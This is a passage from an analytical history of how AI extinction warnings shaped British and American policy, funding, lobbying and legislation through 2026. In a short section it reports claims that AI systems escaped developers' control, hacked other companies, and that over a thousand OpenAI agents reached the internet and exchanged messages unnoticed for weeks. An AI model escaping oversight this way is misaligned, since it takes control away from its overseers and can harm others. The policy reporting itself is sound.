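The omission mattered for the statement of 30 May. The Center for AI Safety had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to the foundation's list of grants, and lawyers for the bankrupt exchange FTX later sought another $6.5 million that had gone to the charity that year. Readers could reasonably have wanted to know that the organisation collecting the signatures depended on donors who already believed the claim, though this was not evidence of Hinton's reasons for signing.

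The complaint that the press left out these ties is too broad. On the day the pause letter came out, Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's main funder and that Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group, was another. Fortune named the institute's co-founders. In July, The Washington Post published a long article on Open Philanthropy and Stanford. Some of the confusion arose because many similar organisations had overlapping members. Horváthová, who makes this complaint about newspapers, wrongly says that Bostrom founded the Future of Life Institute.

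A few of the donors pay for journalism directly. Vox launched its Future Perfect section in 2018, with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, to cover the world's problems in the spirit of effective altruism. The section wrote about human extinction by AI years before most newspapers did. The Tarbell fellowships train journalists to cover AI and help pay for their work in newsrooms, including Time's. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have both funded the programme. Vox says its funders have no control over what it publishes. Tarbell says the same about its donors, and leaves editorial decisions to the newsrooms that host its fellows.

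The collapse of FTX tested Vox's promise. In August 2022 Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project. That November, days after the collapse, Future Perfect's Kelsey Piper published private messages in which he belittled regulators and his own public talk about ethics. Vox disclosed the grant and put the project on hold. The story was very hostile to its donor, though by then he had no more money to give. Transformer, which published the complaint about AI safety's insularity, belongs to the Tarbell Center, so journalists funded by this money do sometimes criticise the movement that supplies it.

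Editorial independence answers only part of the objection. A donor who never reads a draft can still decide that a newspaper will have a reporter on AI safety and none on, say, AI in welfare offices. Over several years, that affects what readers hear about, even if every article is fair. But donor funding can't explain much of what happened in spring 2023. The Tarbell programme was just starting, and The New York Times, Fox News and the Daily Mail needed no grant to feature Hinton, Yudkowsky or Musk.

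The same objection applies to money from AI companies. In 2024 both Time and Vox's parent company signed deals that let OpenAI use their journalism in its products.

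## The British government and the extinction warning

British ministers published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter reached the press. They proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply five broad principles without any new law. They mentioned existential risk in one sentence, where they proposed that a central team monitor dangers no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any task a human can. Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read the extinction statement aloud in a speech, and the following week he hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

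The British government gave the subject one sentence, which was more than it got in Washington, where reporters laughed at the idea the next day. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a response that called the new monitoring team encouraging. So some officials knew the argument before well-known people adopted it.

### From one sentence to a summit

Two weeks after the white paper, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. Hogarth (2023) described a London dinner party where he asked a prominent researcher how far away artificial general intelligence was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old, and became angry that a few private companies could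 make such decisions for everyone. He wrote that God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". By his count, fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories had been working on alignment in 2021.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later, so it can't have introduced Sunak to the idea. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

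Sunak announced the summit in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). On 18 June he appointed Hogarth to lead a new Foundation Model Taskforce with a £100 million budget. The government had committed the money in April, before the alarm peaked, and originally intended the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability, but under Hogarth it concentrated on safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* states that he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and that he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models.

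In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) warned of weapons, fraud and cyber-attacks, and said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then quoted the extinction statement in full, but also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and pointed out that some experts thought it would never happen.

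This is the weak form of the claim, and it is close to the white paper's position in March. Sunak still thought the probability was low, but he now thought it deserved more government effort. He gave an elite cue as his reason, saying that the companies building AI were themselves warning about it, so leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously".

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union. The strongest phrase in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and the text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". The signatories also recognised that "unintended issues of control" might create substantial risks.

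Negotiators had softened the text a little. According to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2023), an earlier draft attributed the possible harm to AI's "most dangerous capabilities", which the final version changed to "most significant capabilities". Both versions of the passage described the harm as "catastrophic" without mentioning extinction, so there is no evidence that China or anyone else removed a mention of it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader noted that the text did not go as far as AI takeover or everybody dying, but still graded the wording "maybe B+".

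The countries promised to study the risks together and meet again, but they set no limit on what anyone could build. Sunak still said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Associated Press).

### Who carried the message into government

Critics saw the influence of effective altruism in all this, and the taskforce did have ties to the movement. In early September it named four partner organisations, three of which had received money from the movement's donors. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Another belonged to the Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.25 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, the latter of which it promised to return. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who described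 himself as "EA-adjacent", joined the taskforce as a researcher. He had a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant to reduce the risk of extinction from uncontrolled AI.

Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired a government research agency and prepared the summit for Sunak, spoke at an effective altruism conference in London that June. He urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or take a secondment there, because officials did not know the arguments. He also warned them that hyping the apocalypse rarely works on policymakers.

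A government spokesperson denied that Clifford was part of the core movement and disputed the movement's influence on AI policy. In response to the charge that the movement served AI companies, Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said many of Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted strong regulation over the industry's objections. Jess Whittlestone said she too worried about companies dominating the discussion and had pressed for more independent experts at the summit. She was about to spend a day a week in the technology department while employed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank with money from Jaan Tallinn's fund.

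Some insiders were uncomfortable. Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, thought existential-risk organisations should not be sending staff into government, because nobody could then trust them as fair regulators or scholars. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, objected that the taskforce listened mostly to industry and that talk of superintelligence was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing.

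The dates suggest that donors influenced who staffed the effort more than why Sunak began it. The taskforce named those partners three months after he announced the summit. Hogarth and Clifford were investors, and Hassabis ran a company, so none of them needed a grant to be heard in Downing Street. But the movement's think tanks had been lobbying ministers about AI for years with little success. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at CSER, doubted that their lobbying had improved and said, "I just think the world's gotten worse."

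They also failed to get the policy that some of them wanted. In the summer of 2023 CLTR presented Sunak's advisers with a paper on regulating the most powerful models. The paper, written partly by staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, explored licensing such models. Sunak's answer in October was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, to test new models. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily.

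### What Britain stood to gain

Britain had left the European Union in 2020, so it had no vote on the AI law the EU was negotiating. A summit on dangers that nobody else was handling gave Britain a role that a medium-sized country could plausibly fill. In June, Sunak pitched London as the home of global AI regulation, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, urged Britain to take on a "problem-solving role" in governing AI.

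The government also had an economic reason to focus on extinction. The New Statesman described Sunak's strategy during the summit as using light regulation and government investment to attract AI companies' European headquarters, while trying to lead the world on AI rules. Strict rules could deter those companies, but the government could address the risk of a remote catastrophe with research and a conference, which suited both aims. Sunak himself said that leading on safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

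He was also unusually keen on technology for a prime minister. He had studied business at Stanford, and he told the Royal Society that he made no apology for being "pro-technology". On the summit's last evening he interviewed Elon Musk on stage. In 2025, out of office, he became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic and said he would give the pay to charity. These jobs are weak evidence about his motives in 2023, but they show how close he was to the industry whose warnings he had taken up.

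Winning votes is unlikely to have been a motive, since YouGov's polls that year found few Britons thinking about extinction by AI. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill noted criticism of the summit's "doom-laden focus". After the summit, Gill judged it a diplomatic success, with Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and Musk all present. Sunak still lost the election eight months later.

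### The retreat

Labour won that election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Hassabis returned to Downing Street to address Keir Starmer's cabinet, which had learned that autumn how little money it had. The New Statesman dates the new government's commitment to AI from that meeting. Hassabis had advised Sunak on the existential threat, and now he helped persuade Labour to adopt the technology. Clifford made a similar shift, writing the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Starmer launched in January 2025.

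The next summits changed as well. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a "significant narrative shift" from safety to adoption. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

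Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. The declaration promised "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI and had little to do with extinction, so the refusal is little evidence that Britain had given up on AI risk. British officials gave national security and "global governance" as their reasons, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes the refusal partly to Britain's wish to stay close to Washington, and welcomes the general move away from Bletchley's emphasis on existential threats.

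Three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle said these were the priorities the team had "always focused on".

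When Sunak announced the institute, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Kyle's list covers only the risks between those two extremes. He openly excluded bias and didn't mention losing control of AI. The institute's work changed less than the description of it, since the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

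Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal analysis, calls this a sharp turn in policy. There was little law to reverse, because Sunak had passed no AI safety act. A prime minister can quickly take up a warning when doing so requires a speech, a summit and £100 million, and his successor can drop it just as quickly. The episode also counts against the idea that the movement had captured the British state, because by 2025 ministers had stopped using its vocabulary even though its donors were still paying for research and think tanks.

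### ControlAI goes to Parliament

Andrea Miotti was one of the sharpest critics of effective altruists' role in 2023. He was working at the time for Conjecture, an AI safety company in which Hogarth had invested. Miotti thought the movement had become subservient to AI companies, and called this a "real regulatory capture story". He went on to found and run ControlAI, a London campaign group that also sponsors videos. The group asks individual legislators for meetings, rather than placing advisers near ministers, and tells them that superintelligence could end the human race.

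*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, says ControlAI used "almost nothing but cold outreach", so it mostly wrote to people it did not know. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, about 6% of the members of the two houses, and they were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

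Roughly four signatures for every five meetings is a startlingly high success rate. It probably overstates how persuasive the argument is, because politicians who agree to discuss superintelligence with a stranger are more curious than most, and one meeting can include several people. ControlAI (2026) reports over 200 parliamentarians briefed by January 2026 and more than 110 British supporters. These figures imply a lower rate of about one in two, though most lobbyists would still be satisfied with that.

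The legislators signed a milder statement than the warnings they had heard. In its central sentence, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Signatories, who include the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton, did not have to predict anyone's death. However, "would" is more definite than anything in the 2023 extinction statement, which referred only to a risk.

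Organised persuasion explains this episode better than it explains any other in Britain. Miotti told the Epoch Times, in an article carried as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. If so, two years of headlines and a summit had not reached them, and a visit did. Donors also played a part, since City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. But the effect of the briefings is hard to isolate, because no comparable set of legislators went without one, and because ControlAI displays supporters' names on its website, which made signing safer for later supporters.

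The results in Parliament were modest. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. ControlAI's lawyers drafted a bill, which the group presented to Downing Street. The group also advised on an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI says just over ten MPs support this "kill switch", far fewer than the forty-odd who had signed its statement.

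### The calls for a ban and a treaty

Kamal Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by the summer of 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading ControlAI's push for that recognition. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in the United Kingdom. This is close to what believers in the strong form say is necessary, though it would apply only in the UK.

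Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among the signatories. Fifteen were former ministers, and another, Robin Butler, had run the civil service. John McDonnell, from Labour's left, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, so the issue had not divided British politicians by party the way it was starting to divide American voters.

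The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher a short speech to propose a bill. Such bills almost never become law without ministers' support. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November.

Parliament's human rights committee also wanted an AI law, but for different reasons. In mid-September it called for an oversight body with enforcement powers to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

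Goldsmith also asked in a written question what ministers were discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield answered for the Foreign Office on 28 September. He acknowledged "serious risks" and mentioned the AI Security Institute's work with its counterparts abroad, but did not use the word "superintelligence". He said existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems in the UK at the point of use, much as ministers had proposed in March 2023.

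## Advisers, bills and campaign money in the United States

A few weeks before Rishi Sunak's summit, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The sums were small by Washington standards. By 2026, groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, though it is hard to show that their spending bought more influence than Open Philanthropy's.

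### Fellows in Congress

The advisers were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity that trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and places them in government for a year or two. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings about where they worked. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three lieutenants, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was proposing to license AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The placements were legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets charities pay the salaries of people they place in government.

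Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 fellowships and then helped launch Horizon as a separate organisation (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Good Ventures, another of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By mid-2025 Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to the recruitment notice *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

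One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, and another studied biotechnology in Russia. Other fellows' work was closer to the donors' interests. The Washington Examiner found that a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, which many effective altruists favour as a way to keep advanced AI chips from China. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to put American buyers of such chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

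Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered such criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and turned down donors who wanted particular policies. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, and Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. But as with donor-funded journalism, the choice of whom to fund can have an effect even if nobody tells the fellows what to do.

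Members of Congress had good reason to want advisers who knew the literature on AI, especially if the advisers were free. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal read Sam Altman one of Altman's old warnings, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs.

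### RAND and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many operations at the time.

That December, Politico reported that RAND Corporation staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for this section. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, pointed out that all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate that September had ended up in the order. Cruz was hostile to the order, but readers can check his claim by comparing the recommendations with the order. A RAND spokesperson said its staff had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.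 Another statement, in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), described researching important topics and sharing that research as RAND's normal job.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was close to the movement. He sat on the board of the trust that oversees Anthropic and had been an adviser to Horizon. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) records another grant of $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order.

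This is better evidence of influence than the fellowships, because RAND's proposals can be matched to the order's text, but it is weaker evidence that RAND changed the president's mind. The White House had already obtained safety promises from the leading companies that summer, and Biden had other reasons for alarm. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain was a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about. The order did not mention extinction, although its definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control by deception. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

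### California's SB 1047

The movement's ideas got their first big legislative test in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Outside groups can formally sponsor a bill there, which means they help to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which works on incomes and corporate power.

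The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. Comparable harm caused by a model acting largely on its own also counted. Wiener's definition did not mention extinction but would have covered it.

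Opponents nonetheless attacked it as a bill about extinction. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, objected that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored already demonstrable harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. OpenAI argued that AI safety was a job for the federal government. Andrew Ng, who had been baffled by the extinction statement, wanted to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since the maker of a general-purpose tool can't foresee everything people will do with it. Researchers who publish their models for anyone to download worried about being held liable for what strangers did with them. Wiener replied that the biggest companies had already promised to do this kind of testing, and that the cost threshold kept small start-ups out.

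Each side also pointed to a financial motive on the other. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the charity sponsoring the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that the bill might bring the company customers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote against the bill, had a new company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was fighting the bill.

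In August, Wiener weakened the bill to meet some of Anthropic's objections. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union supported the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it.

Both camps commissioned polls on SB 1047, and the results depended heavily on who was paying. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that support among Californians rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. A national YouGov poll for an organisation linked to one of the bill's sponsors found 78% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The institute's question described safety tests and liability for catastrophic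 harm, while the Chamber's question described state bureaucrats, fines on small start-ups and jobs leaving California. The 50-point range in support is larger than any effect of wording among YouGov's three versions of the pause question in 2023. This is probably because few people had heard of SB 1047 and had to rely on the pollster's description.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work and miss a small one in a dangerous job. He asked a group of experts that included Li to propose something better, and on 29 September 2025 he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

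| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Write it and follow it | Large developers must publish it and follow it |
| Duty before release | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a report on the model |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
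| Employees who raise the alarm | Protected | Protected |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation that does harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements and dropped the provisions that might have stopped a company from releasing a model. It offers little beyond earlier notice to people who think the next model could kill everyone. But California law now includes the term "catastrophic risk", which covers a model evading its developer's control.

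SB 53 faced its first real test in July 2026, when Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without publishing safety information. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that this might have broken the law, and said that if the case did not lead to enforcement, it was hard to imagine what would. That same week, Illinois' governor signed a law that requires outside auditors, a requirement Wiener had given up in California.

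### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that goes much further than Wiener's. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

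The sponsors gave recent accidents as their reason. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. It also reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Incidents therefore gave politicians something to act on, as believers in the claim would expect, although polls up to April 2026 had shown little growth in the public's fear of extinction.

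*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition sets a lower bar than most writers on the subject do, since it includes a machine that only matches people.

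The ban also covers any system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to automate research. On that description, the bill would outlaw products already in use. Casar, who looks forward to medical breakthroughs, has said that the bill would not pause all AI, but that is hard to reconcile with the text if a court reads "automate" literally.

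Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such AI and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

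The proposal divided people who worry about AI. Employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes him as saying that the most likely outcome on the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and was open to a temporary pause, but he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because it would impose a permanent ban on the United States alone. His objection is also a problem for those who hold the strong form of the claim, because a superintelligence built in another country would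 kill Americans too.

By early December the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, had not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a floor speech that month, but only the president can declare one with legal effect. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. But that majority is made up of Democrats and their allies, many of whom have not backed a ban. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump could veto one that passed.

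### Why left and right populists agree

Sanders came to the subject through concerns about jobs and corporate power. In October 2025 his committee staff warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In March 2026 he proposed halting data centre construction until Congress had regulated AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) described the proposal as a marker for the populist left. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed "the future of humanity" among its concerns, alongside wages, privacy and electricity prices. By December, human survival had become central to his political strategy, according to Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026).

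Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, came to the issue as a longtime critic of large technology companies, which he accused of harming children and silencing conservatives. In a speech in September 2025, he attacked the wish to remake human beings with machines as an offence against workers and Christian belief. That month he and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Energy Department to test advanced systems for risks including loss of control. Hawley put the dangers to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets first. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, went further. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public wanted it.

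These people disagree about taxes, immigration and most other policy, but they all oppose a few very rich companies that are changing everyone's lives without their consent. The extinction claim suits a politician who opposes these companies because it turns a complaint about unfairness into one about survival, and because the companies' own executives have made the claim. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue.

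Most of the legislators seem to hold the weak form of the claim, or to want the remedy for other reasons. When Sanders introduced his bill, he said scientists had been clear that AI was "an existential threat to humanity". In December he was more careful. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he conceded all the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at a few per cent could say the same. Casar's wording, that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", was milder still. He now thinks Republicans might support what he calls a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

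The political scientist Andy Hall found that only 0.7% of Democrats' fundraising emails were substantively about AI, as Transformer reported in July. When they mentioned it, they most often treated it as a tool of money, oligarchy and corruption. Fundraising emails are a fair test of what moves donors to give, and until that summer fear of extinction apparently did not. Yet congressional staff surveyed by the news outlet Punchbowl ranked losing control of AI among the most important challenges for America over the next 250 years. They may well have been more worried about it than voters were, or than their bosses thought it useful to appear.

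### The 2026 elections

Technology investors founded Leading the Future in August 2025 to help candidates who favour light, national rules for AI over differing state laws. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but The Texas Tribune (2026) puts the figure at just over $50 million. Pledges may account for the difference.

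On the other side is Public First Action, a non-profit that can take part in politics and keep its donors secret. It supports three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had contributed $20 million of that, and the public can't identify who gave the other $60 million or so. Anthropic's share did not pay for campaigning, because the company had given it on that condition, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* found.

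By late June, groups that favour more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while groups that favour less had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The industry's committees had more left to spend in the autumn. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still held $31 million in July. The largest balance the article gave for a Public First committee was about $1.3 million, though Public First Action could give these committees more.

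Both sides concealed some of what they did. In Colorado, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a committee that works to elect Latinos. The committee spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel, a candidate in a Democratic primary for the House, and $1 million on advertisements against his opponent. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the payment the day after Rutinel won. This was legal because the reporting deadline fell after the vote, but voters had no way to know that an AI group was involved. A Public First spokesman confirmed the transfer and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself.

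The online advertisements that Transformer examined were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights, and did not appear to focus on AI. Such advertisements may help put a sympathetic person in Congress, but they teach voters nothing about AI or the claim that it will kill everyone. Public First has also criticised Leading the Future for hiding its aims, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this complaint loses much of its force while Public First keeps its own operations opaque.

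The industry's committees have faced a similar charge. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center accused two super PACs funded by Leading the Future of passing more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that this hid who was ultimately being paid. The accusation is legally more serious because it alleges a breach of the rules, whereas Public First used a gap in them.

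### What the money bought

Rutinel's victory is weak evidence that the $2 million worked, since he was already the favourite in prediction markets six months earlier. The best test was a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan, the only race up to June in which the two sides fought each other directly. Public First's Democratic committee spent heavily for Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could count this as a win, but voters might have had many reasons to prefer Lasher. After 35 elections, Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

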